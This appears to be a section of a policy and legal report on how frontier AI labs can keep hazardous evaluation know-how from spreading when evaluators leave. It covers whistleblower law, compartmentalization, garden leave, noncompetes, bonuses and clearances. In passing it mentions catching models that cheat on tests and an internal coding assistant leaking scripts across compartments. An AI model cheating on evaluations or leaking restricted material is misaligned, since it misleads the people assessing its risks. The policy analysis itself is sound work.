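California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most people who run dangerous capability evaluations. Since January 2026, a developer may not use a confidentiality agreement, or any other contract or policy, to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It also may not punish them for reporting.

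The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of AI harm. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

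Suppose the evaluator concludes from Heron's result that A is about to release a model that could cause such an incident. They could report it to the attorney general whatever the Heron clause said. The act would not protect them if they told B, even if they thought B would act more responsibly. Federal trade secret law makes a similar distinction, protecting people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

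This distinction makes it easier to write a clause that protects hazardous information without hiding danger from public authorities. An attorney general's office needs to know that a biology test went badly, and perhaps how badly, but it probably doesn't need the answer key. The office may not have staff who can understand the report.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. After the report, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would change the documents. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

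A non-disparagement clause like this one does little to stop hazardous know-how from spreading. An evaluator could describe a dangerous scaffold to a new employer without breaching the clause, provided they didn't criticize their former employer, but would breach it by telling a journalist that safety testing felt rushed, even if they revealed no results.

### Dividing up what people know

Because leaks are hard to detect, the safest way to protect a secret is to keep it from the evaluator. The central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' plan for protecting AI know-how is compartmentalization, which means limiting each person to the information their task requires. They describe five security levels, each adding to the ones below it and meant to stop a more capable attacker.

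| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How the company divides information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | No formal division, only basic computer security |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with membership lists, code words and separate confidentiality agreements |
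| 4 | A government-backed team of 100 with up to $10 million | Encryption separates the compartments, and independent testers check each one |
| 5 | A top-priority government operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments, and all the work happens at approved sites |

The researchers claim less for the highest level than the table may suggest. They say only that it could plausibly stop most such operations.

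Compartments also limit what evaluators take with them when they change jobs, though most of these evaluators are not attackers. At level 2, someone who tests cyberattacks would have no access to the biology answer key, though they might hear about it from a colleague. At level 3, they would be on the access list for particular tests and results, and the company would know exactly what they had been allowed to see. A could then write a confidentiality agreement for each compartment, much like the Heron clause, instead of one vague promise for everything.

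The judge in FormFactor listed need-to-know access and signed confidentiality agreements among the reasonable steps a company can take to protect a secret. A laboratory that limits access and keeps good records of who had access to what could more easily show in a trade secret suit what an evaluator knew and that it had treated the information as secret.

Compartments could greatly reduce the amount of know-how that moves between laboratories. In the central estimate, 4.5 hazardous items a year pass to new employers and are used there. If compartments cut the number each evaluator knows from five to two and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 12 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.8 items a year. None of the contracts considered so far seems likely to achieve a reduction that large.

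But compartments are least effective for the people who know the most. Someone who wrote a biology answer key knows all of it, unless A splits the writing among several experts who don't see one another's solutions. A head of safety has to compare the cyber results with the biology results before advising on a release. The tester in the network example needs the task, the score and the tool that raised the score. If A keeps these in three separate compartments, nobody will understand the whole test.

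Internal AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant with access to A's whole codebase might show a cyber tester a script from the biology team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security staff at frontier AI companies were increasingly worried about this.

The higher levels would also change working conditions at a laboratory. Level 3 includes monitoring employees' behaviour for signs of theft and banning personal devices for AI research. Level 4 adds searches of employees leaving secure workspaces, reviews of social media posts and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 includes travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The researchers think an ordinary company could probably manage level 3, but the two highest levels might require government help. Their experts mostly agreed that such measures were costly and that strong security was necessary, but disagreed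 about when the benefits would justify the costs.

Some staff would leave rather than accept these conditions. DeepMind's tighter publication rules may already have led some researchers to leave, and a ban on remote work would probably bother more people than a delayed paper. Limiting what each leaver knows could therefore increase the number of leavers. Compartments would still reduce the total know-how lost if they cut what each person knows by a larger factor than they raised departures. In the example above, departures would have to rise two and a half times to cancel the reduction.

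The harm to evaluation quality is more worrying, and nobody seems to have measured it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that compartments slow research and make collaboration harder, especially because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. An evaluator could therefore misjudge how dangerous a model is. Suppose the cyber team discovers that its model does much better if it restarts from a summary after two failures. If the biology team never hears about this, it may report a reassuringly low score that the same method would have raised.

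With access limits, fewer people would also read each failed run, so a small team could easily miss faulty tasks like the seven that METR found. New evaluators would struggle to learn when to distrust a score if they could see only their own scores. An employee who sees one part of a dangerous pattern may also not have enough evidence to make a report that SB 53 protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2, but that protection can't help an employee who doesn't know there is anything to report.

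A could avoid some of these problems by dividing information by how dangerous it is. It could share ways of finding broken tests, checking grading software and catching models that cheat with all its evaluators, since these don't make a model more dangerous. It could reserve the strictest compartments for answer keys, records of successful attacks and methods that get a model past a particular dangerous step. General elicitation methods would be harder to classify, because the restart trick that corrects the biology team's score could also help a criminal. Sharing that trick inside A is probably worth the risk, since it is so simple that B might soon discover it anyway.

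## Contracts that delay leaving or make it costly

However carefully laboratory A divides up its secrets, an evaluator has to write the biology answer key, and that evaluator may resign. A can still try to delay the evaluator's start at laboratory B, make the move expensive, or agree with B to prevent it.

### Google DeepMind's paid wait

Google DeepMind pays some of its UK staff not to work for six months after they quit, and a few for up to a year, Al-Sibai reported in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, two former employees said six months was common, including for some people who had worked on Google's Gemini models, and that senior researchers had one-year agreements. The length depends partly on how long someone has worked at DeepMind and how important they are to it, and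 Google called the terms standard.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from former employees who spoke to Business Insider in 2025, and it isn't clear whether anyone who waited had run dangerous capability evaluations. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) describes the arrangement as a noncompete with continued salary, and some people call it garden leave, but the new employer waits just as long under either name.

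Some staff dislike the terms even though they are paid. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one of them asked in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, said that people wrote to him every week wanting to escape these contracts, and he urged researchers not to sign them. Xataka On's *Google DeepMind Has Made the Dream of Some Employees a Reality* quotes him calling the practice "an abuse of power". Microsoft competes for the same people, so he wasn't a neutral critic. But it is plausible that a year's wait harms careers, because the field changes so fast.

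A former employee also said that start-ups won't wait six months to a year for a recruit. Large rivals can wait that long, so DeepMind's garden leave may push some leavers away from small companies and towards big laboratories, which are more likely to have secure computers and a preparedness team. That would be a small and presumably unintended safety benefit.

A frontier laboratory could afford the salaries. If six evaluators leave A in a year and each earns $500,000, paying all of them for six months costs $1.5 million, plus any shares that keep vesting. A single top researcher can earn several times that in a year.

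### Why a Californian can usually just resign

Most California jobs have no fixed term, and section 2922 of the state's Labor Code lets either side end such a job by giving notice. The section sets no minimum notice period, so an evaluator can leave at once.

Laboratory A could require three months' notice in the evaluator's contract, but would struggle to enforce it because California courts don't order people to carry out personal work. A might instead ask a judge to bar the evaluator from working for laboratory B for three months while A kept paying their salary. This arrangement, known as garden leave, would be a paid noncompete. California voids even narrow noncompetes, and the statute has no exception for paid ones. Some doubt remains because the California Supreme Court doesn't appear to have ruled on garden leave.

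Judges in states that allow noncompetes can also be reluctant to enforce notice periods. In *Bear Stearns v. Sharon* (2008), a broker in Massachusetts had agreed to give 90 days' notice but left immediately for a competitor. A federal judge refused to hold him to the notice period, partly because that would have forced him to remain employed by a firm he had quit.

A fixed-term contract might work better for A. Film studios and record companies have long used a provision in California's Civil Code that lets a judge forbid someone to work elsewhere until a written contract runs out. The person's services must be "of a special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character", and the pay must exceed certain minimums, as any evaluator's salary would. In 2019 a Los Angeles judge ordered Netflix to stop recruiting Fox executives who were still under valid fixed-term contracts, and an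 appeals court later upheld the order.

Suppose A hires the author of its biology answer key on a two-year contract. If the author tries to leave for B after one year, A could ask for a similar order. But A would have to give up its freedom to dismiss the author, and a researcher with several offers might choose a laboratory that doesn't ask for two years. A would also have to move the author to other work some months before the contract ended, or the author would leave with fresh results. No frontier laboratory appears to use fixed terms for this purpose.

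### How fast a secret ages

A delay helps only if the know-how becomes less useful in the meantime. One way to model this is to assume that a rival finds things out at a steady rate by other means, such as its own experiments, published papers and gossip. Let *h* be the number of months it takes for half of a group of secrets to become known to the rival. Half of the rest become known in the next *h* months, and so on. After a wait of *T* months:

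share still unknown = 2^(−*T*/*h*)

If the unknown share halves every *h* months, a six-month wait leaves 25% unknown when *h* is 3 and about 71% when *h* is 12.

The share can be misleading by itself, because the other 75% or 29% are secrets that the rival now knows anyway. The wait delayed them but didn't stop them. If the evaluator would otherwise have passed on every item on arrival, the average delay in months is:

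(*h* ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*))

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The table gives both results for a six-month wait.

| Time for half to become known (*h*) | Still unknown after six months | Average delay before the rival learns an item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 3.2 months |
| 12 months | 71% | 5.1 months |
| 36 months | 89% | 5.7 months |

Six months of garden leave makes an evaluator's short-lived secrets nearly worthless to the new employer, but the new employer soon learns most of them anyway. The leave delays the transfer of long-lived secrets by almost six months, after which the evaluator can still pass on most of them.

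If every evaluator in the central estimate waited six months before joining a rival, the 4.5 hazardous items passed on each year would fall to 1.1 with *h* at 3 months, or 3.2 with *h* at 12. Buck's guess about inside knowledge suggests an *h* of roughly 2.5 months, which would leave about 0.9 items a year. California's ban affects more items by preventing these waits than by causing extra moves, which add only about 0.45 a year. But for most items the waits would have affected, the ban only lets a rival have them a few months sooner.

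The model works badly for a result with a publication date. Suppose A will publish the Heron result in six weeks. The share of outsiders who don't know it stays high until that day and then drops to almost zero, so a seven-week wait protects the result as well as a year-long one. If a researcher resigned on the day one of DeepMind's six-month publication embargoes began and then waited six months, they would arrive at a rival just as the paper came out.

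The evaluator's skill at spotting a misleading score hardly spreads to others during six months of garden leave, so B still gets almost the full benefit of it afterward. But in the meantime, B may have released a model whose dangerous abilities the evaluator would have noticed. Garden leave therefore delays the most useful and least hazardous thing an evaluator brings.

Waiting also changes the mix of items the rival doesn't know. Suppose an evaluator knows ten hazardous items, of which eight are cyber results and two are biology solutions. Half of the remaining cyber results become known every three months, while the biology solutions have an *h* of 36 months. After a year, the rival is still unaware of about 0.5 cyber results and 1.6 biology solutions on average. The share of biology solutions has risen from a fifth of the items to three quarters of those remaining.

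All this assumes that A cuts off the evaluator's access on the day they resign. An evaluator who keeps that access through six months' notice leaves knowing the results from their final week.

### Britain's reforms and garden leave

The British government will work with industry on the details of its promised law on noncompetes, according to reports cited by Crane. The law's effect on DeepMind's staff will depend largely on whether it also covers garden leave and notice periods.

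Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reported that the founders behind September's open letter fear a ban on noncompetes alone could push companies towards other ways of keeping staff. The founders also described a collective action problem, since no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicted in October that firms would use more garden leave instead.

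Burnham promised options on restrictive practices more widely, according to Ingham. Сизов reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would also look at long notice periods. But the Department for Business and Trade had suggested in its working paper that workers might benefit if employers switched from noncompetes to garden leave, because garden leave is paid.

If the law covers only noncompetes, DeepMind could probably rewrite its contracts so that researchers give six months' notice and spend it at home on garden leave. English courts will enforce a reasonable period of garden leave if the contract provides for it. One option in the working paper would cap noncompetes at three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six months for smaller ones. With *h* at 3 months, half of a researcher's secrets are still unknown to the new employer after a three-month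 wait, and a quarter after six months.

### Shares that vest later

A laboratory usually gives its researchers shares that vest, or become fully theirs, over several years. A researcher who leaves early loses the unvested shares, so resigning costs more as the company becomes more valuable.

California lets a company make shares conditional on an employee staying, but generally not on the employee avoiding competitors after leaving. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), a company stopped paying a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor, as the pension plan provided. The California Supreme Court held that section 16600 made this condition void because it penalised him for taking a lawful job. The court's wording left room for restraints needed to protect trade secrets, the same possible exception it declined to rule on in *Edwards* four decades later.

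*Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) reached the opposite result. A stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay as discounted shares, which he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned early and claimed that part of his pay as unpaid wages. The court ruled against him because he had not met the condition for earning it. The court was applying wage law, not noncompete law, but the condition covered anyone who resigned, whether or not they joined a competitor.

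Suppose an evaluator at laboratory A has $2 million in unvested shares. A can probably make the shares lapse when the evaluator resigns, under *Schachter*, but it probably can't make them lapse only if the evaluator joins laboratory B, under *Muggill*. An evaluator who leaves for B would lose the same amount under either clause.

In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), an employee had cashed in stock options worth more than $900,000 and joined a competitor within six months, which his agreement with IBM did not allow. The Ninth Circuit held that California's policy didn't prevent IBM from recovering the money, because the agreement left him free to work in most of his field. The California Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Edwards* in 2008, so a laboratory would be unwise to rely on *Bajorek* now.

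The lawful kind of forfeiture is poorly targeted because an evaluator loses as much by joining a university or the British government's testing team as by joining a rival. Only a rival is likely to offer $2 million to make up for the loss, so an evaluator who might have gone to a nonprofit such as METR may instead stay at A or join a rival, the kind of employer A was most worried about.

### Bonuses and section 16608

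A retention bonus works similarly, but A may pay it in advance and demand it back if the evaluator leaves. Assembly Bill 692 restricted such repayment terms by adding section 16608 to the Business and Professions Code. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that exit fees keep workers from changing jobs in the same way as other illegal restraints.

The section took effect on January 1, 2026, but a second bill, AB 1697, then suspended it for the whole of 2026 and applied it to contracts signed on or after January 1, 2027. The bill also ended pending claims based on the first version. No state senator voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1697* (2026). Employees might still challenge a 2026 contract on other legal grounds, as Rosenquist points out in *California's TRAP Reset*. It is unclear which rules apply to a contract signed in 2026 and amended a year later.

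From 2027, an employer generally can't make a worker pay a debt, fee or penalty because the job has ended. Repayable bonuses are an important exception. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), allows them on these conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The employer tells the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and gives them at least five business days to do so.
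- The repayment shrinks in proportion to the time served, carries no interest and ends within two years of the payment.
- The employee can choose to receive the money at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.
- The employee has to repay only if they chose to leave or the employer dismissed them for misconduct.

The first version covered only bonuses paid when someone joined. AB 1697 removed that limit, so an employer can also offer repayable retention bonuses to current staff (Wilson Turner Kosmo, *2026 California Legislative Summary*, 2026).

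Suppose A pays an evaluator $2.4 million in January 2027 on a two-year agreement. If the evaluator resigns after six months, they must repay three quarters of the money, or $1.8 million. If they resign after 18 months, they must repay $600,000. If A breaks the rules, the repayment term is void and the evaluator can sue for their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees. A term requiring repayment only if the evaluator joined a competitor would probably also be void under *Muggill*.

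Bonuses of this kind reduce the number of moves, but they don't make the know-how that evaluators take with them any older, because an evaluator who waits for the bonus before resigning keeps learning about new models in the meantime. If bonuses cut departures to rivals by a third and changed nothing else, the central estimate would fall from 4.5 items a year to 3.

A could get around this by offering the Heron evaluator a bonus for staying until the company publishes the Heron report, paid on that day. The evaluator could still resign earlier and give up the bonus, but would not have to repay anything. The evaluator would also keep working, which makes this cheaper than garden leave. This may be the best contract available to a California laboratory for a result that is a few months from publication, but it would not help with an answer key that A never intends to publish.

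### Recruiting old colleagues

To avoid losing several evaluators to B at once, A could ask each of them to promise not to recruit former colleagues for a year after leaving. This promise, usually called a non-solicitation clause, wouldn't stop an evaluator from taking a job at B.

California courts used to accept some of these promises, and an appeals court upheld one in *Loral v. Moyes* (1985). In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), another panel doubted that *Loral* had survived *Edwards*. AMN and Aya both supplied hospitals with travelling nurses. Several recruiters had left AMN for Aya after promising not to solicit AMN's employees for at least a year. The nurses on AMN's books counted as its employees, so the promise kept the recruiters from doing their normal job. The court held that the promise was void.

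A federal judge in *Barker v. Insight Global* (2019) saw no reason to limit the *AMN* decision to recruiters. That makes it harder for A to argue that its clause doesn't restrain evaluators from practicing their profession because they aren't recruiters, and the 2024 amendments make that argument harder still.

A has more protection before the evaluator leaves. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law publisher secretly helped a competitor pick out and recruit the publisher's staff while he was still president. The California Supreme Court held that he had breached his duty to the company. A head of safety who did the same could be liable. But an evaluator who has already moved to B and calls a former colleague to say the work is interesting has probably done nothing wrong.

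### No-hire agreements between laboratories

Instead of relying on employees' contracts, laboratories might agree not to recruit from each other. Some of Silicon Valley's best-known companies have done this before, and it cost them a lot of money.

In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. Staff could still apply for jobs at the other company, but many engineers learn what other employers would pay them from unexpected calls, and the agreements reduced the number of calls. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, and Google dismissed the recruiter. The six companies settled the suit and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements.

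Their employees then sued in a class action that covered about 64,000 people and also named Lucasfilm as a defendant. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low. The following year she approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel. The other three defendants had already agreed to pay $20 million.

Frontier laboratories would say that they wanted to contain dangerous knowledge, not to hold down pay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A and B would be making much the same argument if they claimed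 that competition for evaluators endangers the public.

A promise not to recruit is more likely to survive under federal antitrust law if it is a necessary part of genuine joint work. AMN and Aya, for example, had once cooperated to supply nurses, and Aya had promised not to recruit AMN's staff. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that this promise served the cooperation, so a court had to weigh its benefits against its harm to competition, and Aya lost its antitrust claim. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each lent evaluators to a shared safety project, a promise not to recruit one another's staff during the project might also survive.

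A California court could still refuse to enforce the promise under section 16600, and the evaluators could sue.

Even if the law allowed it, a no-hire agreement would be a poor safety measure. The companies most likely to sign one are members of the Frontier Model Forum, and moves between them are the least worrying. A biology specialist could still join a developer with weak safeguards, and might be more likely to if the Forum's members refused to make an offer. With fewer employers competing for them, evaluators would also earn less, and some people would choose another field.

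### A short, voluntary pause

One narrower proposal avoids many of these objections. A would choose the few people who know its most hazardous results and, when one of them resigned, offer three months on full pay with no access to company systems. The person could refuse the offer, and shares would keep vesting during the three months.

Garden leave for only the evaluators who know the most hazardous items would cost much less than garden leave for everyone. Of the 12 evaluators who join rivals each year in the central estimate, one might know 49 hazardous items and the others one each. With *h* at 3 months, three months of leave for all 12 would cut the number of items passed on from 4.5 to 2.25. Leave for only the person who knows 49 would achieve over 80% of that reduction for about a twelfth of the cost, or about $139,000 on a salary of $555,000.

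But the person who knows 49 items is probably a biology specialist, and those items may have an *h* of several years. If *h* is 36 months, 94% of them would still be unknown to the new employer after three months. The pause would be much more effective for someone who knows a few cyber results that A is about to publish.

A voluntary offer would also tend to attract evaluators who take promises seriously, and they are already unlikely to reveal an answer key. Someone who plans to impress a new employer with A's secrets would decline and start the new job right away. The pause might still prevent some accidental disclosures, because even a careful person can let a result slip in the first week at a new job, when colleagues ask what they have been working on.

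California law probably permits the pause if A sets it up as ordinary employment. The evaluator would agree to resign in three months instead of today, stay on the payroll without duties, and remain free to leave at any time. A should avoid asking the evaluator to promise, in advance or in return for a lump sum, not to work for B until a certain date. That promise would probably be an unlawful noncompete, even if A paid for it.

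B can help without making a deal with A. It could decide that a recruit from another laboratory's biology team will start three months after accepting the offer, or will work on something else for the first few months. Antitrust law applies mainly to agreements between competitors, so a policy that B adopts alone is much safer. B might lose some candidates, but it would also reduce the risk of a trade secret suit.

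To make the pause compulsory, the legislature would have to add an exception to the chapter containing section 16600 and amend the newer sections that make it unlawful to use or enforce a void noncompete. A reasonable exception might cover only people with access to named results, last no more than three months, require full pay including shares, and leave people free to join governments, universities and outside evaluators. An independent body would have to confirm that the results were hazardous. Otherwise A could label its best commercial ideas dangerous and use the law to stop staff from joining B.

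Changing the law to allow a compulsory pause hardly seems worthwhile for a few months' delay in a handful of moves a year, though a voluntary pause is inexpensive enough to try. A compulsory pause would also give evaluators a reason to fear their employer when they might be deciding whether to report a danger. Legislators do sometimes make exceptions for particular industries, as AB 1697 did for bonuses paid by securities brokers, investment advisers and insurance businesses. But that exception concerns money, and California has made its rule against noncompetes stricter in recent years.

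### Government clearances

Governments already employ people who know dangerous information, and mostly let them change jobs. An American with a security clearance signs a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information, and can go to prison for breaking it. A weapons designer can leave one contractor for another, but may share the old secrets only with new colleagues who hold the right clearance and need the information for their work.

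This suits a biology answer key much better than a pause does, because the duty lasts as long as the information is dangerous, and a criminal penalty frightens people more than a civil claim that A may never be able to prove. But a spoken leak would be just as hard to detect.

The government can't simply extend the system to A's results. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Biology tests that A writes and funds itself usually fall outside that definition. Nuclear weapons are different, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design even if a private person worked it out. Congress would have to pass a similar law for biology or cyberattacks, or the government would have to commission the most sensitive tests itself.

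Either approach would harm evaluation in the same way that strict compartments inside a laboratory would. Many AI researchers are not American citizens and would struggle to get a clearance. California's attorney general, like anyone else outside the federal government, would find it hard to act on a result that only a few officials could see.

Clearance rules rarely impose a waiting period, so the government passes a separate law when it wants one. Since 2022, for example, some former intelligence staff have had to wait 30 months before working for a foreign government. This kind of rule is more targeted than garden leave because it depends on who the new employer is. A similar law for evaluators could restrict moves to employers that Congress considered dangerous without restricting moves between Anthropic and OpenAI.
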